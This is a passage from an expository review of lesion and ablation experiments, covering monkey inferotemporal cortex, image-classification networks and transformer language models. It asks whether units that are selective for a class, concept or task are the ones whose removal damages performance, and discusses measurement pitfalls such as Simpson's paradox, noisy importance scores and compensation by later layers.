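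*Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* describes lesions of TE and of TEO, the part of IT just behind it. Removing either area in both hemispheres mildly impaired categorization, whereas removing both areas caused a severe and lasting impairment. If TE depended entirely on TEO for its input, removing TEO alone should have been nearly as harmful as removing both. The paper's explanation is that the two areas work in parallel. If so, each could partly make up for the loss of the other, like B1 and B2 under reader 1, although the brain also has time to reorganize after a lesion.

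No experiment has yet silenced all the face neurons in both hemispheres at once. Azadi and colleagues note that many muscimol injections deep in the brain would be risky, and they propose engineered receptors instead. Experimenters could add the receptors to one patch at a time over several sessions, then silence all the patches together with a single drug. Rodriguez, Li and colleagues (2025) have begun to apply this kind of method to image recognition in *Chemogenetic investigation of image recognition in Rhesus monkeys*.

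## Removing selective units from image-recognition networks

In an artificial network, unlike in a monkey's brain, an experimenter can easily remove every unit with a given preference, or just one of them, and test the network on the same images before and after.

### The procedure

The experimenter starts with a trained network and a set of labelled images that were not part of its training, then follows these steps:

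1. Run all the images through the intact network. Record its accuracy and each unit's mean response to each class.
2. Calculate each unit's selectivity index from those means.
3. Choose one unit and hold its output at a fixed value for every image. In a convolutional network, hold the whole feature map at that value.
4. Run the images again and note how far accuracy falls.
5. Restore the unit, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.
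6. Calculate the correlation, across units, between the selectivity index and the fall in accuracy.

Nobody retrains the network along the way, so it can't compensate for the missing unit as the monkeys with a silenced LIP did.

Many experimenters measure *cross-entropy* instead of accuracy in step 4. For each image, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, so lower is better. It reveals damage too slight to change any answer. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still gives the right answer, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

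### Zero or the average

Later layers are trained on a unit's normal range of activity. Morcos and colleagues point out that fixing a unit at a value it rarely produces would probably harm performance drastically. Some of that harm would come from the unnatural input, so the experiment would make the unit's information look more important than it is.

A hypothetical network with ten equally common classes contains units S and N. Unit S has an activity of 10 for images in one class and 0 for all others, so its selectivity index is 1 and its average activity is 1. Unit N has an activity of 8 for half the images in every class and 12 for the other half, so its selectivity index is 0 and its average activity is 10.

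| Unit | Replacement | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| S | Zero | −10 on a tenth of images, none on the rest |
| S | Average (1) | −9 on a tenth of images, +1 on the rest |
| N | Zero | −8 or −12 on every image |
| N | Average (10) | +2 or −2 on every image |

Zero is a normal value for S but not for N. Setting N to zero shifts every sum that N feeds into, as silencing the untuned unit U did in the earlier toy system. Setting units to zero could therefore make unselective units look more important than selective ones, even if neither kind carries much useful information.

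Most experiments on image networks still set removed units to zero rather than to their average activity. Zero did less damage than the average when Morcos and colleagues removed more and more units from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. This may be because a selective unit held at its average is slightly active on images that would normally leave it silent, and the effect adds up over many units. In a few of the fully connected networks that Amjad and colleagues tested, the average was slightly less harmful than zero. The better choice seems to depend on what the units normally do. Morcos and colleagues compared the two values while removing many units together, so their comparison doesn't show whether the choice affects the correlation in step 6.

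### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues applied the procedure to their three networks and measured the damage by cross-entropy on test images. In the network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had minimal effect. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective feature maps tended to do more damage.

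This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. Later layers, where units are more selective on average, showed no relationship. The results were similar with mutual information in place of the selectivity index.

Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained after some or all of the labels had been shuffled at random. A network can get images with shuffled labels right only by memorizing them. The researchers removed units in random order and measured each network's accuracy on its training images, since a network trained on fully shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to new images. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals. The researchers reason that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so any given unit is more likely to hold something the network needs.

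The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks trained with various settings, robustness to removal correlated with accuracy on new images at 0.914.

*Batch normalization*, a common technique that rescales each unit's activity during training, made networks more robust to the removal of units and made the units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm a network. The evidence is indirect, since batch normalization also changes much else about training. Robustness to random removal shows only that a network depends little on any one unit, whatever its units respond to. Later experiments tested the suggestion more directly by penalizing selectivity during training.

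### What overall accuracy hides

If each of $K$ classes has the same number of test images, the fall in overall accuracy is the average of the falls in the separate classes:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

With 1,000 classes, losing one class completely therefore costs at most 100/1,000 = 0.1 percentage points, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose that removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in every class. Overall accuracy also falls by 0.2 points, twice the largest possible fall from losing a whole class, even though the change in any one class would be too small to notice. Measuring importance by overall accuracy therefore tends to favour units that help a little with every class.

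Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, answered Morcos and colleagues by measuring accuracy separately for each class. They tested AlexNet, an early eight-layer convolutional network, and an 18-layer network, each trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In the Places version of AlexNet, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. An average drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the total.

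Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point.

Looking for the worst-affected class can exaggerate the damage, because the largest of 365 noisy numbers will be large by chance. Suppose removing a unit changed 4% of the answers at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Places has 200 test images per class, so the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the worst class would typically lose about 4 points. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller ones could be.

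Zhou and colleagues also ran a control that helps with this problem. They treated a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit, then rotated the axes at random so that each new axis mixed many units. They set the activity along one new axis to zero and rotated everything back. Removing a real unit generally did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random mixture. They picked the worst class in both cases, so chance alone does not explain the difference.

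However, random mixtures are a weak baseline. Leavitt and Morcos propose a harder test. For a preference such as curves, the experimenter would remove either a curve-selective unit or a combination of units that together represent curves, then measure accuracy on images of round objects. If removing the combination lowers accuracy more, the network relies more on selectivity spread across units than on selectivity within single units.

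### How well selectivity predicts the damage to a class

Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy in the worst-affected class, and they concluded that selectivity predicts a unit's importance to individual classes well. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiment, put the correlation at about −0.22 (negative because a loss counts as a negative change in accuracy) and called it relatively weak. This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

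Selectivity was better at predicting *which* class would be most impaired by removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues calculated how selective each unit in the last convolutional layer was for each class. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict the worst-affected class from these values, then tested it on two other networks. It was right for 38% of units, whereas random guessing among 365 classes would be right for about 0.3%. A unit's preference can therefore help identify what it contributes to, even if it is a poor guide to how much the network would lose without it. Similarly, in the study of 25 sites in IT, recordings helped predict which tasks silencing would impair.

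The correlation may be weak partly because other units can replace a selective one. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) scored each unit by how its activity related to that of other units in the same layer, without using class labels. Their scores suggested that units with clear class preferences were easy to replace, which would explain why they were not critical.

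Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, also questioned the common practice of training a linear classifier on a layer's activity and assuming that the units it relies on matter to the network. Such classifiers pick out highly selective units. When they removed these units from four ImageNet networks, performance fell only slightly, and only in some cases. A classifier added by the experimenter can learn to use a unit that the network's own later layers give little weight, as unit A in the toy system illustrates.

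A unit's importance may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training images). Removing units only after training would not reveal this role.

### Helping one class at the expense of others

A selective unit that helps a network recognize one class could still slightly impair its recognition of others. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, using AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19. They removed units from two late 4,096-unit layers in each network and tested the networks on five easily recognized ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 categories.

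Less selective units were again more important overall. The correlation between selectivity and the rise in cross-entropy after a unit was removed was −0.43 in the first of the two AlexNet layers and −0.09 in the second. The figures for VGG-19 were −0.32 and −0.10. The effects were tiny, with a median rise in cross-entropy of 0.053% in the first AlexNet layer, and removing some selective units improved performance. "Unselective" is relative here, since one of the study's examples of a non-selective unit had a selectivity index of 0.71, compared with 0.96 for a selective one.

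Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 units in the first AlexNet layer that had above-median selectivity and whose removal improved overall performance. Removing such a unit typically made the network worse at the unit's preferred category and better at the others. The improvement is unsurprising, because they had selected units whose removal raised the average across all 1,000 categories, and 999 of those are not the preferred one. The decline in the preferred category is more informative, because it shows that these units helped the network recognize their preferred categories even though removing them improved overall performance.

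### Selective for what?

Units can be selective for features other than class. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ukita measured how strongly units preferred lines and edges of a particular orientation. In early layers, removing orientation-selective units did more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues found that the less class-selective units mattered more in early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. The same unit could fit both findings, because vertical edges occur in pictures of dogs, lorries and aeroplanes alike. A unit that responds only to vertical edges could therefore have an orientation selectivity near the maximum and a class selectivity near zero.

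Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked at preferences for visual concepts such as snow and trees. They studied a 16-layer network trained on Places and used a separate program to mark where each concept appeared in an image. For each unit, they took the regions where its activity was in its top 1% and calculated how well these regions matched the marked ones:

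$$\text{match} = \frac{\text{area that is both active and shows the concept}}{\text{area that is active, shows the concept, or both}}$$

Some units matched concepts that were not among the training labels. One responded to aeroplanes, although the network had learned only scene labels such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway". Such concepts can appear in many classes. If trees appear in half of 365 scene classes and a unit responds equally to those classes, its class selectivity index is only about 0.33, even if it detects trees reliably.

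Bau and colleagues then removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and measured how well the network could tell each scene class from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They also removed units in groups, according to their individual importance for ski resorts:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
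|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four units reduced accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. The pattern was similar for other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy to 53.0%, close to chance.

Classes also seem to share units. Misclassifying every image in one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, but removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered it by 0.7, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many classes, so measuring selectivity for a single class would be a poor way to find such units.

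The experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that the network's ability to recognize a given scene depends heavily on a few units in this layer, and that the important units tend to have recognizable preferences. It does not show that selectivity for a concept causes large deficits, because they chose the units by how much damage removing each one did. A group of units chosen this way should be important almost by definition. They did guard against chance by ranking the units on training images and testing on new ones.

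*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none. The distribution of a unit's incoming weights gave an indication of its importance.

### Comparing units within a layer

Selectivity rises from early layers to late ones, whereas the damage from removing a unit usually falls. Pooling the layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if selective units matter more within each layer. Here is an example with four made-up units:

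| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Loss of accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 0.1 | 6 points |
| 2 | Early | 0.3 | 8 points |
| 3 | Late | 0.6 | 1 point |
| 4 | Late | 0.8 | 3 points |

In both layers, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but the correlation between selectivity and damage across all four units is −0.72. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

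Amjad and colleagues argue that it explains much of the conflict. They trained small fully connected networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged results over 35 to 50 networks for each setting. They ranked units by mutual information, or by how differently a unit responds to one class than to images in general. They removed units from the bottom or the top of the ranking and compared the damage with that caused by removing units in random order.

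When all the units of a digit-recognition network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the lowest-ranked units did more damage than removing units at random. This mostly removed first-layer units, which detect general features that the next layer needs. Within a single layer, however, removing the most informative or selective units generally did the most damage.

But Simpson's paradox cannot fully explain Morcos and colleagues' result. When they analysed layers separately, the early layers of their CIFAR-10 networks still showed a negative correlation. Kanda and colleagues also found negative correlations within single layers of much larger networks. Amjad and colleagues found weaker relationships in networks trained with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks.

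Inactive units may also have strengthened the positive relationship. A unit that never fires has no selectivity and no importance, so a layer with many such units will show a positive relationship even if selectivity doesn't predict importance among the units that do fire. In one 250-unit layer of a CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 units were active. Removing all the others had a negligible effect, while removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images.

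### Removing groups of selective units

*Selectivity considered harmful* suggests that the studies may conflict because they rely on removing single units, which can mislead when other units carry the same signal. Removing a whole group of units partly avoids this problem and is closer to the experiments on cortex, where one injection of muscimol silences many neurons with similar preferences.

Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time picking the unit whose removal would most reduce the remaining accuracy on a particular class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by an average of 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

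Kanda and colleagues instead chose groups by selectivity, counting units above the median index as selective and the rest as non-selective. They removed many units from a layer at once and varied the proportion of each kind among those that remained. The network performed best with a mixture of both. Removing a less selective unit from an otherwise intact network usually does more damage than removing a more selective one, but a layer made up only of less selective units would not necessarily work well.

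In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single network would develop separate systems for faces and objects. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognizing faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognizing objects. Dobs and colleagues therefore trained networks on both tasks, then ranked the units for each task by how much removing each one impaired performance. In later layers, removing the top-ranked units for faces as a group mainly impaired face recognition, and removing those for objects mainly impaired object recognition. The networks had developed largely separate groups of units for the two tasks, although nothing in their design required this.

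As in the ski-resort experiment, the researchers ranked units by the effect of removing them rather than by their responses. The results show that face recognition depended on a distinct set of units, but they don't show that looking for units that prefer faces would have identified that set.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested that more directly. They used a network trained without category labels by a *contrastive* method, which makes the network respond similarly to altered versions of the same photograph and differently to different photographs. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words emerged anyway. Prince and colleagues identified them by their responses to pictures of each category, much as researchers use brain imaging to find face patches. Removing different groups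 of these units impaired recognition of different things.

Prince and colleagues' result is better evidence that selectivity predicts causal importance, because they chose the units before measuring the effect of removing them. But a network trained without labels doesn't classify images, so the experimenter has to add a readout that does. The deficits depend partly on how that readout weights the units, and a different readout might rely less on the selective groups.

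Janini (2025) examined face- and scene-selective features in another contrastively trained network, this one with 50 layers. The findings support the idea that such training can produce properties of category-selective cortex, but they also show specific shortcomings of the network as a model of the brain.

Neuroscientists call it a *double dissociation* when removing one group of units impairs task X more than task Y and removing another group does the reverse. They often infer that the two tasks rely on separate systems. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites work showing that inferences from single lesions can be misleading, even with a double dissociation. In a network, the inference would be safer if researchers also removed larger and smaller groups, and random groups of the same size.

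A deficit after removing a group of units also doesn't show that every unit in the group matters. In the toy system, removing A, B1 and B2 together makes reader 1 miss every face, although A contributes nothing. To discover this, an experimenter would have to remove only B1 and B2 and compare the result with that of removing all three.

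## Removing selective neurons from language models

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of product reviews and found a single unit, now well known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later trained a classifier to judge sentiment from the network's activity. It did about as well without the unit, so other units evidently carried similar information. But the classifier was an addition to the network, so the result doesn't show how much the network's own predictions depended on the unit.

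Newer experiments remove neurons from *transformers*, the kind of network behind current language models, and test the model's own output. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. The heads and blocks add their outputs to a running total called the *residual stream*, which all later layers take as input. The model converts the final total into a probability for each possible next token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

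A common measure of damage is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and higher values are worse.

### Neurons chosen by their activity

Words with two meanings are useful for testing selectivity because the word stays the same while its meaning changes. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how differently each neuron responds to two senses of a word, such as the financial and river senses of "bank". Their index is the difference between the two mean responses divided by the standard deviation, essentially the size of *d′*. They called a neuron sense-selective if it scored above 2, and sense-blind if it was active for the word but scored below 0.5. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

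They then replaced the chosen neurons' activity with its average at the position of the ambiguous word, in all layers at once. Each group contained the same number of neurons from each layer. For 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons per group, perplexity changed as follows:

| Neurons removed | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
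| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The sense-B neurons clearly mattered most for their preferred sense. The result for sense A is less convincing, because removing random neurons changed perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction. But a more direct test supports the general pattern. GPT-2 normally favoured words that fit the correct sense 73% of the time. Removing selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and removing sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1.

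Ait Hou and Hwa also measured how much each removal changed the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons had 3 to 5 times the effect of removing the same number of sense-blind or random ones. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it had only 1.2 to 2.1 times the effect. Larger models may have more neurons that carry the same sense, so losing any one group matters less. The absolute effects were tiny in all models. The study matched the groups by number of neurons but not by how much removal changed their activity, so selective neurons may have had larger effects partly because they lost more activity.

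*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes training classifiers on a model's activity and searching for key neurons for each part of speech. Removing the key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. The figures were 59.2% and 4.1% for adjectives, and 22.3% and 4.9% for nouns. The key neurons mattered more than random ones, but to show that their effects are specific, we would also need to know whether removing the key neurons for verbs affects adjectives.

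Other researchers have borrowed a brain-imaging method called a *localizer*. Neuroscientists find the regions of a person's brain that process language by comparing responses to language with responses to a control condition, such as strings of meaningless syllables. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of contrast to select units in language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that removing those units significantly impaired performance on language tasks. But the method gave mixed results for reasoning, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). A neuron that detects digits can respond more to arithmetic problems than to other text without helping to solve the problems.

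### Neurons that recur across models

Separately trained models often develop neurons that respond to the same things. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match, and called these *Rosetta neurons*. In larger models, Rosetta neurons tend to be more selective, while the rest stay relatively unselective.

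In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons had a match in GPT-2. Dravid and colleagues found that zeroing these neurons raised perplexity much more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons. They drew the unmatched neurons from the same layers in the same proportions and repeated the draw five times.

They also suggest why selective neurons might be important. A model probably represents more features of text than it has neurons, so most neurons have to respond to a mixture of features (*superposition*). Suppose the feature ranked $r$ has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, and the model can afford to isolate only some features in neurons of their own. Let $s_r$ be the strength of a feature in its best neuron, relative to everything else that neuron carries. If making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns, the best allocation is

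$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cut-off $r_0$, and zero for the rest. With $\beta = 2$ and a cut-off of 100, the 10th feature gets a score of 99, the 50th gets 3 and the 100th gets 0. The most selective neurons would therefore carry the features that most improve the model's predictions.

The theory also predicts that the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons. In the models studied, it grew roughly as the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons.

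The removal experiment fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because Dravid and colleagues chose neurons for recurring, not for being selective. Rosetta neurons may also differ from the others in average activity, and setting a very active neuron to zero can do extra damage for the reasons given in the section on image networks. A stronger test would compare the effects of removing selective and unselective neurons with the same average activity.

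### Estimating a neuron's effect from its gradient

Activity alone leaves out how later stages use a neuron. In a language model, no single weight captures this, because a neuron's output can reach the final prediction through many later heads and blocks. But an experimenter can calculate the *gradient*, the rate at which the model's loss changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Multiplying the two gives an importance score:

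$$\text{importance}_i = \text{average of } \left| a_i \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} \right|$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $L$ is the loss, usually the cross-entropy. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's activity went to zero, assuming the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the activity changes.

Suppose one neuron has an activity of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, while another has an activity of 2 and a gradient of 0.2. The first is five times as active, but its score is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the second. The main advantage of this method is speed. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all its neurons for a piece of text, whereas removing neurons one at a time would take a separate pass for each.

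Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used both kinds of ranking to find neurons for Chinese and English. They tested 17 models with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters from five developers, and repeated the test in nine of them with neurons ranked by the difference in activity between the languages. After removing the top-ranked neurons for one language, they checked whether the model's loss rose significantly more for that language than for the other:

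| How they ranked neurons | Chinese neurons mattered more for Chinese | English neurons mattered more for English |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 17 of 17 models | 5 of 17 models |
| Difference in activity | 7 of 9 models | 7 of 9 models |

The first ranking suggests that models have specialized neurons for Chinese but usually not for English. The second ranking does not show this asymmetry. Wu and colleagues explain that a neuron can be very active for a language without much effect on the model's predictions.

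The removals still had some specificity in every model. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the English neurons damaged Chinese more than English, by 4.2 on the study's scale, but removing the Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English by 8.8. If each removal is scored by how much more it damaged its own language than the other, English scores −4.2 and Chinese 8.8, for a total of 4.6. This total was significantly positive in all 17 models. The test set had only 12 sentences per language, so the results for individual models are less certain than the overall pattern.

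Selecting neurons by activity also tends to overestimate their selectivity, because the highest scores are partly due to chance. When Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that preferred a concept such as Paris, the top neurons in one model had a selectivity (*d′*) of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them, but only about 2 on new sentences. A weak relationship between selectivity and causal importance could therefore partly reflect errors in measuring selectivity.

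### Neurons shared by related tasks

Han and colleagues used a version of the gradient method that compares two nearly identical inputs. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The score for each neuron is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each input and $M$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative. The first factor measures selectivity, here for "keys" over "key". The second measures how much the answer depends on the neuron. A neuron with a large response to "keys" still gets a low score if nothing downstream uses that response to choose the verb.

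The researchers applied this to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons). They then tested each model on a different task while giving those neurons the activity they would have had on that task's alternative input.

| Source of the removed neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
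|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The average for tasks in the same domain mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the average would be about 19 points. Even so, in all four domains, neurons chosen on one task mattered much more for related tasks than for unrelated ones.

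This is stronger evidence than the ski-resort experiment, which used the same task to choose the units and to test them. But it supports a combination of selectivity and downstream influence, and does not show that selectivity alone would have been enough. The replacement activity also carries information about a wrong answer, so it could push the model toward that answer as well as remove information. Han and colleagues report similar results when they replaced activity with zero or the average, so this push is probably not the main explanation.

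### Necessary for a task, or for everything

Removing a group of neurons can ruin performance on a task because the model needs them for every task. Feed-forward blocks that turn tokens into a usable form would be like the petrol in Anderson and Sternberg's example, which a car needs but which doesn't determine its speed. Li and Subramani (2026) therefore measured both necessity and specificity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

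They studied *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. For each example of a task, they used gradient-based scores to find the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that made this list in at least half of 1,000 examples. They removed the circuit, compared the result with removing a random set of the same size and type, and calculated

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

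If accuracy is normally 80% and falls to 70% without the random set and to 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. To measure specificity, they compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage to the same task from removing the circuits of five other tasks.

They did this for circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and again for circuits made of single neurons. The tasks included addition, logic and school science questions. With the main scoring method, the results across five models were:

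| | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were necessary for most tasks but hardly specific to any of them. A second scoring method gave a larger specificity gap of 5.4 points. Most of these circuits shared the same feed-forward blocks, so removing the circuit for addition could harm performance on science questions as much as removing the circuit for science questions.

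The neuron circuits were far more specific, with a gap of 26.8 points under the second method, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In one task, identifying who receives an object in a sentence, removing the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. The circuits for different tasks had almost no neurons in common, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. This exception fits Han and colleagues' finding that related tasks share neurons.

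Perhaps so few neurons recurred because a model uses different neurons for different addition problems, or because the scores are too noisy to identify the same neurons twice. Of all the neurons in the two scoring methods' circuits for the same task, only about 16% appeared in both.

### How reliable is one neuron's score?

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tests whether importance scores replicate in small models that write out their reasoning before answering school mathematics problems. One of these models has 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Mishra split the texts used for scoring into two halves, measured how removing the same neurons affected results on each half, and compared the two rankings. A neuron whose importance is stable should rank about equally high in both.

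| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

A single neuron's rank in one half therefore hardly predicts its rank in the other. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024. A disturbance to the calculation about the size of a rounding error changed the loss by 0.0001, about four times as much.

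Groups do better because removing 100 neurons at once can have a much larger effect while adding only one dose of measurement error. Suppose the true effects of single neurons have variance $S$, each measurement adds an error with variance $E$, and the effects of neurons in a group simply add up. The expected correlation between the halves for groups of $G$ neurons is then

$$\rho_G = \frac{GS}{GS + E}$$

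A correlation of 0.059 for single neurons implies that $E$ is about 16 times $S$. For groups of 100, the formula then gives 0.86, fairly close to the observed 0.781. For groups of 30, it gives 0.65, well above the observed 0.367, so the assumptions are only roughly right.

The effects of removing individual neurons were not additive. Mishra took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the change in loss from removing each whole group with the sum of the changes from removing its neurons one at a time. The sums were negative for all 50 groups, which would mean that removing any of the groups should improve the model, but removing the whole group increased the loss in 45 of the 50 cases.

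Mishra attributes this to individual effects that cancel out. But cancellation should make the sums small and sometimes positive, and they were always negative and typically about ten times as large as the group's real effect. A small systematic error could produce this pattern. If each measurement were too low by 0.00001, the sum for 100 neurons would be too low by 0.001. The neurons could also back each other up, as B1 and B2 do under reader 1, so that damage appears only when many are missing. We can't settle the question with effects this close to the limit of measurement.

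The study's results for neurons are also limited to one family of models, and its gradient-based scores failed a check against real removals, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Even with a low correlation across all neurons, a small minority could still be important, because most of the ranked neurons hardly matter.

Another of Mishra's experiments suggests that a minority of neurons matters much more than the rest. Removing the top 1% of neurons by importance raised the loss on the model's written reasoning by 0.70, compared with 0.007 to 0.085 for random groups. Han and colleagues also found large effects when they removed more than a thousand top-scoring neurons. Gradient-based scores can therefore identify a set of neurons that matters, even if they can't reliably rank the neurons within it.

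Mishra also looked for neurons that were important *specifically* for reasoning, by subtracting each neuron's importance for other text. Removing these did less damage to reasoning than removing the neurons with the highest overall importance:

| Share of neurons removed | Rise in loss, most reasoning-specific | Rise in loss, most important overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
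| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

This resembles the finding from image networks that less class-selective units can matter more for overall accuracy. The neurons a model needs most for reasoning may be ones it also needs for other text.

### Which output to score

The score also depends on which of the model's words count towards the loss. Mishra compared scoring attention heads on the final answer with scoring them on the written reasoning. The reasoning usually already states the answer, so the model only has to copy it, and it can do so even if the experimenter has removed a head that helped to find it. The final-answer score therefore barely reflects a head's importance for solving the problem.

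Mishra then pruned the heads that each method scored as least important. With the same number of heads removed, models pruned using scores based on the reasoning did better, by 27.6 percentage points in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 32.2 in another. The results for two 7-billion-parameter models were too variable to be conclusive.

Weight size was a poor substitute, since removing the 40 heads with the smallest weights left one of the smaller models with only 1.2% accuracy. Barrett and colleagues had described weight size as one of the best indicators of importance for feature maps in image networks, but this evidently doesn't hold for attention heads.

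### How later layers can hide a loss

Removing part of a network leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but later layers take their input from the residual stream, so their activity can change in ways that compensate for the missing part. McGrath and colleagues described this compensation in 2023 after removing whole attention layers, and called it the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads.

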